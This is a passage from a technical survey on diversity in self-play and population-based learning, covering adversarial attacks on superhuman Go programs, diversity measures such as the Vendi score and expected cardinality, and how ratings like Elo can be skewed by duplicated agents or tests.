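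To measure the width, they find a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix and put the strategies it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of the rest, and repeat. In the example above, dynamite forms the first cluster and the three ordinary throws form the second. They prove that if a population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. A population therefore needs enough variety to cover the styles at its current level, and it should need less as its skill approaches the peak.

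Part of the evidence is a proof that very long cycles exist. In Go, each player could use its first moves to spell out an identity number in stones on its own half of the board. The two players could then look up their numbers in a shared table and let the listed winner win. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies lose games on purpose, so they are weak. The proof shows that a wide middle exists, but not that the top narrows above it.

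Czarnecki and colleagues found evidence for the narrowing in small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They generated about 1,000 agents per game by varying how far ahead a search program looked and which random choices it made, and the clusters were largest at middling skill. In a simple learning test, they started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in an artificial game with a perfect ranking, but no population size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

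There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The agents are a small sample of the possible strategies, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ that are behaviourally distinct. A search program that looks far enough ahead can solve a very small game, so the strongest agents may have less room to differ in style than they would on a full-sized board. The data for the video game StarCraft II came from 900 agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar system, many of them trained against earlier agents. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the shape there partly reflects how AlphaStar was trained.

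Some games, such as Blotto, don't fit this pattern at all. In Blotto, two players each divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever puts more units on a field wins it. Any predictable division has a counter, so the best players must mix many divisions, and the clusters keep growing with skill. Losing variety in such a game therefore becomes more dangerous as players improve.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

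Full-sized Go is a harder test of the idea that variety matters less at the highest levels of skill. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs.

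KataGo's opponent won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour.

The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. If these three players were the whole sample, Czarnecki and colleagues' method would put them all in one cluster, like rock, paper and scissors. Their sample of search programs contained no agents trained to exploit one particular opponent, so it could have missed such cycles. The attacker is not a strong player, so a population of only the best agents could leave a weakness like KataGo's untested.

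Other Go programs had the same weakness. The attacker beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, without any training against either. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Similarity between separately trained systems can therefore also do harm, because a second system may not catch the first one's mistake.

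Repairs have so far worked only against attacks that the program had already met. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from known attacks to its training. The new version resisted the original attacker but lost to newly trained ones.
- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a defender that beat the attackers from earlier rounds. Newly trained attackers still beat it, though one of them rarely won when the defender searched more deeply.
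- A program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

A narrow range of training opponents is a plausible but unproven cause of the weakness. The third test makes the usual network design an unlikely explanation, and Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. They suggest that a program whose only opponent uses exactly the same reasoning may explore little, and so may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails on rings. They also leave open the possibility that the cause is a more general failure of deep learning.

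The nine-round experiment revealed a second problem. All its attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and contents in ways that humans handle easily. The defender learned to resist each version but not a general rule that worked against the next. This could mean that the attacks were still too few and too similar, or that the network generalises poorly however many it sees. Training comparable Go programs against narrow and broad sets of opponents, then attacking both, would help distinguish these explanations. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles, a method that adds new best responses to a growing set of opponents, but they did not test it. Nobody measured a fall in KataGo's diversity either, so the case shows the harm that untested opponents can do but doesn't establish that a collapse occurred.

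### Does training with varied agents help?

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) compared populations of different sizes in four simple video games. They measured diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in every game, but they produced better agents in only two.

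| Game | What the players do | Did larger populations produce better agents? |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | six players pick apples that stop regrowing if they pick too many | no |
| Traffic Navigation | eight players reach their destinations without colliding | no |
| Overcooked | two cooks make soup together | yes |
| Capture the Flag | two teams of two compete | yes |

In Capture the Flag, the Elo rating rose from 751 for a single agent trained by self-play to 936 for populations of two, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for sixteen. Adding a second agent produced almost half of the total gain. By the standard Elo formula, agents from populations of two would win about 74% of matches against the self-play agents, and agents from populations of sixteen would win about 53% against those from populations of eight.

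In the other two games, agents trained alone did as well as those from populations of eight. McKee and colleagues don't establish why. Their measure counts any difference in action, including differences that lead to the same result, so the extra variety may not have mattered for the task. They also trained these populations on a single map. In a separate experiment, training on more maps improved performance on unfamiliar maps in all four games, so agents may need varied surroundings more than varied players.

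In *Relationship Between Generalization and Diversity in Coevolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiño and Yao (2009) asked whether methods for keeping a population varied produce strategies that beat unfamiliar opponents. They used a prisoner's dilemma with four levels of cooperation, repeated for 150 rounds. In each round, two full cooperators earn 4 points each and two full defectors earn 1 each. When a full defector meets a full cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

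The player who cooperates less in a round earns more, so a player that always defects fully can tie but never lose. The final test counted ties as losses for both players, which makes constant defection the best possible strategy. By this measure, a population that converged on constant defection would not have been harmed by its loss of diversity.

Chong and colleagues evolved populations of 30 strategies and tested the evolved strategies against 100,000 random ones. The table gives averages over 30 runs. The last column counts an opponent as beaten if any of the population's top five strategies beats it, so it assumes a perfect way of choosing among the five.

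| Method | Beaten by the top strategy | Beaten by any of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary co-evolution | 62% | 74% |
| Competitive fitness sharing (more credit for beating opponents that few others beat) | 90% | 95% |
| Implicit fitness sharing (credit for doing best against a given opponent) | 55% | 92% |
| Pareto co-evolution (keeps strategies that no other matches or betters against every opponent) | 69% | 92% |
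| Reduced virulence (lower scores for the biggest winners) | 45% | 68% |
| More mutation (25% instead of 5%) | 47% | 82% |

Only competitive fitness sharing clearly improved the top strategy. Implicit sharing and heavy mutation seem to have produced specialists, which were no better individually but together beat more opponents. This variety is useful only if we can keep several strategies and tell which one to use. Its value also depends on the opponents. Against 20 strong opponents, each the best of a million random strategies, the top five strategies from implicit sharing beat 50% and the top five from ordinary co-evolution beat 40%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

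Competitive sharing may have succeeded because it rewarded wins, as the final test did, rather than because of variety. Ordinary co-evolution selected strategies by total points, so two cooperators earning 4 points a round did well in training, but the final test counted their tie as a loss for both. A fairer comparison would have included ordinary co-evolution that selected strategies by number of wins.

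Varied opponents can also be too weak for players to learn much from them. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) compared ways of evolving players for the board game Othello. Players selected for beating randomly generated opponents scored 86% against new random opponents, compared with 80% for players that had evolved by playing each other. But they did relatively poorly against strong opponents and were among the worst in a tournament between methods. Players from two co-evolving populations with some random opponents added also scored 86%, and they did better against strong opponents, which a test against only random opponents would not have shown.

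### When partners have to fit together

In cooperative games, several ways of playing may be equally good as long as both partners use the same one or take complementary roles. Agents that share a convention do well together, and a loss of diversity harms them only when they meet a partner that plays differently.

In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained by self-play from separate random seeds. In one game, two agents score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. Five sets of four agents covered an average of only 2.8 landmarks per set, and in one set all four agents favoured the same landmark. Chance alone could explain this, since four agents choosing independently and with equal probability would cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7, landmarks on average. Because nothing in training spread the agents across the landmarks, gaps could appear even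 without pressure to choose the same one.

The 20 self-play agents in Overcooked shared a stronger habit. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up most of each agent's recorded actions, about 80% on average, and serving made up 0%. Teiletche and colleagues then trained new agents, called cooperators, to work with these populations. The cooperators learned to handle dishes and soup but almost never put an onion in the pot. With a new partner that also only collected and served soup, they scored zero. With one that filled and started the pot, they averaged 242 points.

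The self-play agents' failure to serve soup suggests that they were poorly trained as well as alike, so similarity may not explain the whole gap. In Teiletche and colleagues' own method, a language model describes different styles of play and writes a program for each. Cooperators trained with these programs averaged 121 points across four unfamiliar partners, compared with 63 for those trained with self-play agents, though scores varied widely between runs. The cooperators trained with the programs took on every job in the kitchen, depending on what their partner left undone.

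A further experiment varied only the number of distinct partners. Every cooperator trained with eight partners for the same length of time, but some of the eight could be clones. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator failed almost completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, the worst result improved sharply. The measured diversity of the partners levelled off after about four. The unfamiliar partners were simple scripts with fixed roles, so preparing for human partners might require more variety.

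## How is diversity measured, and what does each measure miss?

A population can look varied by one measure and uniform by another. This is partly because researchers may compare the agents' make-up, actions or results, and partly because they combine pairwise comparisons into a single number in different ways.

### Make-up, actions and results

The distance between two agents' genotypes is a poor measure of how differently they behave. If two units in the same layer of a neural network swap places along with their connections, many entries in its list of weights change, but the network behaves exactly as before. In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) therefore compare agents by their actions. They record each agent's action in the same sample of situations and treat the resulting list as the agent's position in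 a space of behaviours. This measure can miss differences that appear only in situations outside the sample. For example, two Go programs could agree on every ordinary position but handle a ring of stones differently.

Comparing agents' actions also doesn't show how much a difference between them affects their results. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that a slight change in behaviour can have a huge effect on the final reward, as in a maze. This is a reason to compare the agents' results, given by their rows in the payoff matrix.

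But a payoff row only shows how an agent does against the opponents in the table, so it can also hide differences between agents. Against an opponent that throws rock, paper and scissors equally often, an agent that always throws rock and one that always throws paper both average zero. Against an opponent that always throws scissors, the rock agent wins and the paper agent loses.

### Why average distance rewards clusters

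The simplest way to summarise a population's diversity is to average the distances between all pairs of agents, but this average can be high even when many agents are identical. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, give an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on top of one another in each corner. Points spread over the whole square average only 0.71.

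Parker-Holder and colleagues give a similar example with five equally good policies, each described by two numbers. Four are at the corners of a square, (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the fifth is in the middle at (0, 0). The average distance between pairs is 1.93. If the middle agent copies one of the corner policies, the average rises to 2.05, although the population has lost one of its five behaviours.

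An alternative measure of diversity is the determinant of a similarity matrix. The entry in row *i*, column *j* is the similarity of agents *i* and *j*, which is 1 if they behave identically and close to 0 if they have little in common. For two agents with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0.75 when *s* is 0.5 and about 0.02 when *s* is 0.99.

For more agents, the determinant is the squared volume of a box with one edge per agent. Each new agent multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which measures how poorly even the best blend of the existing agents reproduces the new one. A near-copy multiplies it by almost zero, however far away the other agents are, so the determinant detects clusters. Moving two clusters further apart can keep raising the average distance, but the near-copies inside each cluster keep the determinant close to zero.

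A single exact clone makes the determinant zero, so it can't distinguish four different agents plus a clone of one of them from five identical agents. The determinant also tends to shrink as a population grows, which makes populations of different sizes hard to compare. It can even rise when two agents become more similar. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, the third of three agents has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. When the similarity between the first two rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the determinant rises from 0.278 to 0.312, because the third agent becomes harder to reproduce as a blend of the others.

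The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, copes better with clones. It starts from the same similarity matrix and divides every entry by the number of agents, *n*. The eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1, and the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If the population consists of several unrelated kinds and the members of each kind are identical, the nonzero eigenvalues are each kind's share of the population. Four equally common kinds then score 4, no matter how many clones each has.

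The table compares the three measures for two invented populations of four agents. The first has two pairs of near-copies, with a similarity of 0.99 within each pair and 0 between pairs. In the second, any two agents have a similarity of 0.5. Distance is 1 minus similarity.

| | Average distance | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of near-copies | 0.67 | 0.0004 | 2.06 |
| Four moderately different agents | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.93 |

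Only the average distance ranks the two pairs as more diverse.

The Vendi score gives little weight to rare kinds. Nine copies of one question and one unrelated question score 1.38, although there are two kinds. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score with a setting, the order, that controls this weight. For the same ten questions, order 0.1 gives 1.90 and infinite order gives 1.11. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

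Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure: it should rise whenever any distance rises, treat a duplicate as worse than any distinct item, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. For example, they found a case in which the Vendi score fell from 1.941 to 1.916 when one of three points moved further from both of the others. They constructed two measures that meet all three requirements, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

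### Measuring variety in text

Self-BLEU, from Zhu and colleagues' *Texygen* (2018), works on the surface of a text. For a collection of *n* texts, it is

(1/*n*) Σ BLEU(text *i*, all the other texts),

so a lower value means more variety. The result depends on the length of the phrases it compares. In *Texygen*'s own results, a text generator called LeakGAN was more repetitive than one called TextGAN for phrases of up to two words (0.966 against 0.942), but less repetitive for phrases of up to three (0.913 against 0.931).

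Self-BLEU also doesn't always show how far a collapse has gone. If a hundred questions consist of fifty that each appear twice, every question has an exact match and self-BLEU is 1, the same as if all hundred were identical. The Vendi score would be 50 in the first case, if the fifty questions are unrelated, and 1 in the second. Self-BLEU can also be low when all the questions are paraphrases of a single question. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that some researchers have found self-BLEU weak at detecting a model that produces only a few kinds of output.

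Researchers usually apply the Vendi score to text by turning each text into an embedding and comparing the embeddings, so the score depends on which differences the embedding captures. Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), and none could detect variety of topic when the embedding captured writing style.

Su and colleagues separate diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. A proposer that stops writing geometry questions loses variety. If it still writes a few but devotes 90% of its output to algebra, it loses balance. If it covers as many topics as before but they are all branches of algebra, it loses disparity.

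For each component, Su and colleagues built series of five datasets in which only that component changed, then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Each dataset had 10,000 items, either artificial points or sentences from Wikipedia. No measure responded to one component alone. On the sentences, graph entropy did best, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the correct order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average pairwise distance did much worse on sentences than on artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against it.

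The logarithm of the determinant ranked disparity perfectly for the artificial points, but its correlation fell to 0.24 for the sentences. Its advantage in detecting clusters therefore doesn't guarantee good results on real text. About 18% of the sentences were not really about their assigned topic, and a different embedding changed some of the rankings. The benchmark also doesn't show how well the measures work for longer texts such as mathematics problems.

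Epiplexity addresses a different question, which is how much structure a model with limited computing time can extract from data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it by imagining that we want to describe a dataset *X* in as few bits as possible. We first write down a program *P* that predicts the data, which takes |*P*| bits. We then record whatever the program failed to predict, which takes log₂(1/*P*(*X*)) bits, where *P*(*X*) is the probability it gave to the actual data. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, let *P*\* be the one with the smallest expected total. Then

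S_T(*X*) = |*P*\*| and H_T(*X*) = E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*X*))].

S_T is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and H_T is the remaining randomness. E is the average over the data the source might produce. One sentence repeated a thousand times has little of either. Random passwords have a lot of randomness but almost no structure, because the best program gives every possible password the same probability. Working computer code has far more structure to learn.

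In practice, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and measure how far its prediction error is above the final value during training. Suppose the average errors per word on four equally long blocks of text are 5, 3, 2 and 2. The errors on the first two blocks exceed the final value by 3 and 1 per word, and the total excess over all the words is a rough measure of what the network has learned. For random passwords, the errors might be 5, 5, 5 and 5, so there is no excess.

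Epiplexity is not strictly a measure of diversity. A thousand unrelated passwords are varied but score low, while a long text on one difficult subject could score high. The score typically rises with the amount of data, so comparisons need datasets of equal size. It also depends on the learner. Liu and colleagues, in their work on programming self-play, point out that the same data can be structured for a strong model but effectively random for a weak one, and that data too simple or too hard for the model scores low. This makes epiplexity useful for judging whether a particular solver can still learn from a proposer's data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains a text generator to maximise it. But Finzi and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any given task.

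### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues object that measures based on weights or behaviour ignore performance. They don't want to reward agents for losing in new ways, so they count only differences among the agents that matter at equilibrium. Their effective diversity is

*d* = **p**ᵀ⌊**A**⌋₊**p** = Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢ pⱼ* ⌊*aᵢⱼ*⌋₊.

**A** is the population's payoff matrix, with entries *aᵢⱼ*. The brackets with a plus sign replace every negative entry with zero. The list **p** contains the probability *pᵢ* that a Nash equilibrium of this matrix assigns to each agent, and **p**ᵀ is that list written as a row. The formula gives the average amount by which the first agent wins when we draw two agents independently from the equilibrium mixture, counting a loss as zero.

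In rock-paper-scissors, players at equilibrium choose each throw a third of the time. Each of the nine ordered pairs has probability 1/9, and the first throw wins in three of them, so *d* = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3.

Adding a second rock raises the number of agents from three to four. At equilibrium, the two rocks split the 1/3 probability that the single rock had, so the total probability of each kind of win is unchanged and *d* is still 1/3.

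Now suppose the new agent throws dynamite, which beats all three ordinary throws. The equilibrium uses only dynamite, which ties with itself, so *d* falls to 0 even though the population still contains four different behaviours.

Effective diversity also depends on by how much agents beat one another. If each agent throws its favourite move half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, the average winning margin between different agents falls from 1 to 1/16, and *d* falls from 1/3 to 1/48.

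Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, criticise the focus on winners because weak agents may still be good at rare tasks or serve as stepping stones to stronger strategies. Effective diversity can't show whether such agents remain, because the score falls to zero as soon as a dominant agent appears, even if every other agent survives.

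### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a diversity measure that counts every agent, whether or not it belongs to the equilibrium. It uses a determinantal point process, which picks a random group of agents and rarely puts similar ones together. The diversity score, called expected cardinality, is the average size of the groups the process picks.

The calculation begins with the matrix **L** = **MM**ᵀ, where **M** is the payoff matrix and **M**ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. To get the entry of **L** for agents *i* and *j*, we multiply their payoff rows together entry by entry and add up the products. The probability of picking a particular group is proportional to the determinant of the part of **L** that belongs to its members. If two agents have identical rows, this determinant is zero, so the process never picks both. The average group size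 is

Tr(**I** − (**L** + **I**)⁻¹) = Σ λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ).

Here **I** is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of **L**.

Expected cardinality discounts clones but still rises when one is added. For rock-paper-scissors, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, and the score is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. With a second rock, they are 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the score rises to 5/6 + 5/6, or about 1.67. One reason is that the process, which never picks both rocks, now has two chances to pick one. The second rock also adds a column to the payoff matrix, which makes the other agents' rows longer. Even if we measure all four agents against only the original three opponents, the score rises to about 1.58.

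With dynamite instead of the second rock, all four eigenvalues are 3 and the score is 3. The table also includes the rank of the payoff matrix, the number of rows left after we discard those that are weighted sums of the others.

| Population | Agents | Rank | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| With a second rock | 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
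| With dynamite | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Adding dynamite doubles expected cardinality and reduces effective diversity to zero. Both scores are correct, because expected cardinality measures how varied the agents' results are, while effective diversity measures how much the agents in the equilibrium beat one another.

Perez Nieves and colleagues prefer expected cardinality to rank because rank counts a trivial difference between agents as a complete one. For example, one agent might play rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and a second might play them 98% and 2% of the time. Based on payoffs against pure rock, paper and scissors, adding the second agent to the first doubles the rank from 1 to 2 but raises expected cardinality only from 0.66 to 0.79. However, adding an exact clone of the first agent would raise expected cardinality just as much.

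The scale of the payoffs also matters. If rock-paper-scissors scored 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, instead of 1 and −1, expected cardinality would rise from 1.5 to 1.99 and effective diversity from 1/3 to 10/3, even if everyone played the same way. Comparing two stages of training fairly therefore requires the same scoring scale and, for expected cardinality, the same opponents.

### How much a new agent adds

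Liu, Jia and colleagues measure how much a candidate agent would add to a population's diversity in two ways, one based on results and the other on behaviour.

The first uses the convex hull of the payoff rows, which is the set of all results that the population can get by mixing its agents in any proportions. The score is the squared distance from the new agent's row to the nearest point of the hull,

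min ‖**A**ᵀ**β** − **a**‖²,

where **a** is the new agent's list of results, **A** is the existing agents' payoff matrix and **β** is a list of mixing proportions. The minimum is over all lists of proportions that are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose a population has only rock and paper, and we record each agent's results against rock, paper and scissors, in that order. Rock's row is (0, −1, 1), paper's is (1, 0, −1), and scissors' is (−1, 1, 0). The mixture of rock and paper nearest to scissors is half of each, with the row (½, −½, 0). The squared distance between that row and scissors' is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The distance is 0 for a second rock and for an agent that throws rock and paper equally often.

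The hull can also reward an agent for losing. If the population already has all three throws, dynamite's row of (1, 1, 1) scores 3. An agent that lost to every throw would have the row (−1, −1, −1) and would also score 3.

The behavioural measure uses occupancy, which is how often an agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a situation *s* and an action *a*, it is

ρ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(*s* at step *t*) π(*a* | *s*),

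where the sum runs over all steps *t*, P is the probability of being in *s* at that step, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent then chooses *a*. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In a game with more than one player, ρ covers the joint actions of all of them. The occupancy mismatch is the difference between two such distributions, one with the new agent playing and one with the population's current equilibrium mixture playing in its place, both against the same opponents.

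This comparison can give a high score to a copy of a strategy the population already has. In a game with a single move, occupancy is the probability of each action. The equilibrium mixture in rock-paper-scissors plays each action a third of the time. If we measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, a second rock scores ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible score, even though the population already has a rock. The hull distance gives the same copy a score of 0, so it makes sense that Liu, Jia and colleagues use both measures.

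### Why more varied results need not make a population stronger

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, ask whether a population with a larger hull is harder to exploit. To answer this, they define population exploitability as

PE(Π) = ½ Σ max *v*(Π′ᵢ, Π₋ᵢ).

Π is a pair of populations, one for each player, and the sum runs over the two players. For player *i*, Π₋ᵢ is the opponent's population and Π′ᵢ is any set of strategies that the game allows player *i* to use. The function *v* is player *i*'s average result when both sides choose the best mixtures of their available strategies. When both players have the same population in a symmetric game, PE is the exploitability of the population's safest mixture.

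For example, a population of rock and paper is safest if it throws rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. The best replies, paper and scissors, then gain only 1/3, so PE is 1/3. Ordinary exploitability can be misleading because researchers usually compute it for the equilibrium of the population's own payoff matrix. That equilibrium is to always throw paper, which loses to scissors every time, so its exploitability is 1. Liu, Jia and colleagues, who had proposed essentially the same measure as PE with the opposite sign, give a clearer example. One player has all three throws and the other has only rock. The first player's equilibrium strategy is to always throw paper, so that player looks fully exploitable, although it could be safe by throwing all three equally often.

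Yao and colleagues prove that a larger hull of payoff rows is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. In their counterexample, the opponent can throw rock, paper or scissors. The learning player also has improved versions, which beat the ordinary throw of the same name and otherwise get the ordinary results. The learner's population has ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, while the opponent's population has only rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. There are two candidates to add:

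| Agent | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (not in the opponent's population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scissors (already present) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Improved rock (already present) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Candidate 1: improved scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Candidate 2: half ordinary rock, half improved rock | +½ | −1 | +1 |

Improved scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors against everyone in the opponent's population, so it adds nothing to the hull. The second candidate enlarges the hull, but only because it does worse against rock than the improved rock already in the population does. The learner can guarantee an average of 1/3 against any opponent with improved scissors, but only 1/5 with the second candidate. A payoff-based bonus would therefore favour the second candidate even though improved scissors gives the learner a better guarantee.

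The example works because the opponent's population has no scissors player. If the payoff rows covered every possible opponent, a larger hull could never reduce the result a population can guarantee. The measure is flawed because it treats results against a limited set of opponents as a full description of an agent. In a co-evolving population, the set of opponents is always limited, and it narrows as diversity falls.

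Yao and colleagues propose measuring how far a new agent's behaviour is from that of every mixture of existing agents, so improved scissors would count as new. They prove that expanding the set of available mixtures never raises population exploitability. But the expansion may not lower it, because an agent that always loses also behaves in a new way.

Population exploitability (PE) does not measure diversity. If the rules allow dynamite, which beats rock, paper and scissors, a population of those three has a PE of 1, while a single dynamite player has a PE of 0. PE is also hard to compute in large games, because it requires finding the best opponent. The attack on KataGo proved that the program was highly exploitable, but failing to find an attack would not have proved it safe.

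### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agents have different code or weights? | Distance between genotypes | Different code that behaves identically |
| Do they act differently? | Vendi score of their actions, or the determinant if the populations are the same size | Differences in situations outside the sample; whether the differences affect results |
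| How many kinds of text are there? | Vendi score of embeddings | Differences that the embedding doesn't capture |
| Can this solver still learn from the text? | Epiplexity | Whether the topics are varied; whether the learning is useful |
| Do the equilibrium agents still beat one another? | Effective diversity | Weaker agents that may be useful later |
| How varied are the results against these opponents? | Expected cardinality | Skills that no current opponent tests; it also rises with clones |
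| Would a new agent add new results? | Distance to the convex hull | Whether the new results are better or worse |
| How badly could an outsider beat the population's safest mixture? | Population exploitability | Whether the agents are alike; opponents that nobody has found |

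## How does the choice of rating push agents together or apart?

A rating reduces an agent's many results to one number, and selection keeps the agents with the highest numbers. The most common ratings average over the opponents or tests present, so adding copies of one opponent or test can change every agent's rating. The effect on diversity depends on which strategies or skills the copies favour. The population keeps changing if they favour a counter-strategy, but agents become more alike if they favour a single skill.

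### Average win rate and Elo

An agent's average win rate is the share of its games that it wins. It counts a win over a beginner as much as a win over a champion. Elo, the rating system used in chess, adjusts for the opponent's strength. It predicts that a player with a lead of *d* points wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

An agent with a 100-point lead has a predicted 64% chance of winning, and one with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance. After each game, the winner gains 32 points (16 in some versions) multiplied by its predicted probability of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. In the 32-point version, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points lower adds about 3.

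Elo is still a kind of average. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If everyone plays everyone equally often, two players with the same number of wins get the same rating, no matter whom they beat.

Elo ratings mispredict some matches when agents beat each other in a cycle. In Go results analysed by Balduzzi and colleagues, AlphaGo version A beat version B 70% of the time, B always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat A 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

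### Extra copies of an opponent

Suppose a population consists of rock, paper and two copies of scissors, and each agent plays every other once. Rock beats both scissors and loses to paper, for a total of +1. Paper beats rock but loses to both scissors, for −1. Each scissors beats paper, loses to rock and ties with its copy, for 0. With only one scissors, all three strategies would have scored 0, so rock has the highest score only because scissors was duplicated.

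Elo has the same problem. Its ratings for this field settle with rock about 92 points above scissors and 183 above paper. These ratings predict that rock beats paper 74% of the time, although rock always loses to paper.

This distortion promotes rock, which beats scissors, rather than scissors itself, the copied strategy, and so helps to keep the population cycling. But it doesn't protect every rare strategy. Among 98 scissors, one rock and one paper, rock's total is +97 and paper's is −97, so selection would probably eliminate paper, and rock would then take over.

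Copies of an agent in the population can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each does better than the other against some opponents. This can't happen in a strictly transitive contest, where the better agent does better against every opponent. As agents become more alike, their contests tend to become transitive, so copies should usually distort the ranking less.

Some leaderboards give developers a reason to enter copies of their own models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated this using data from Arena, where people compare the answers of AI models. One extra copy could raise a model's rank, especially where several models had nearly equal scores. The benefit was much smaller on the text leaderboard and mostly disappeared for the best and worst models. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports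 Elo only as a supplement to win rates, because redundant agents can distort the other ratings even when one agent's rating is fixed as a reference point.

### Extra copies of a test

Near-duplicate tests can push agents towards the same behaviour. Suppose an exam has eight nearly identical algebra tests, one geometry test and one probability test. Each agent has ten hours to practise, and each hour raises its pass rate in one subject by 10 percentage points. An hour of algebra adds 8 points to an agent's average, while an hour of geometry or probability adds 1. Every agent trying to maximise its average therefore spends all ten hours on algebra, even if no agent copies another.

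The table compares four ways of spending the ten hours. The all-rounder divides them equally among the three subjects.

| Rating | Algebra specialist | Geometry specialist | Probability specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten tests | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Each subject counted once | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Counting each subject once removes the pressure towards algebra. It lets different specialists survive, but it doesn't reward the agents for differing from one another.

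Someone has to notice that eight of the tests measure the same thing, which is hard in a collection of thousands. The repetition may also be deliberate. If users ask about algebra eight times as often as geometry, the simple average reflects their needs better.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that uses the results to detect copies. It is based on a game in which two players each choose an agent from the field, and the payoff matrix determines the outcome. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its average result against the Nash equilibrium mixture of this game. Effective diversity also uses equilibrium weights, but to describe a whole population.

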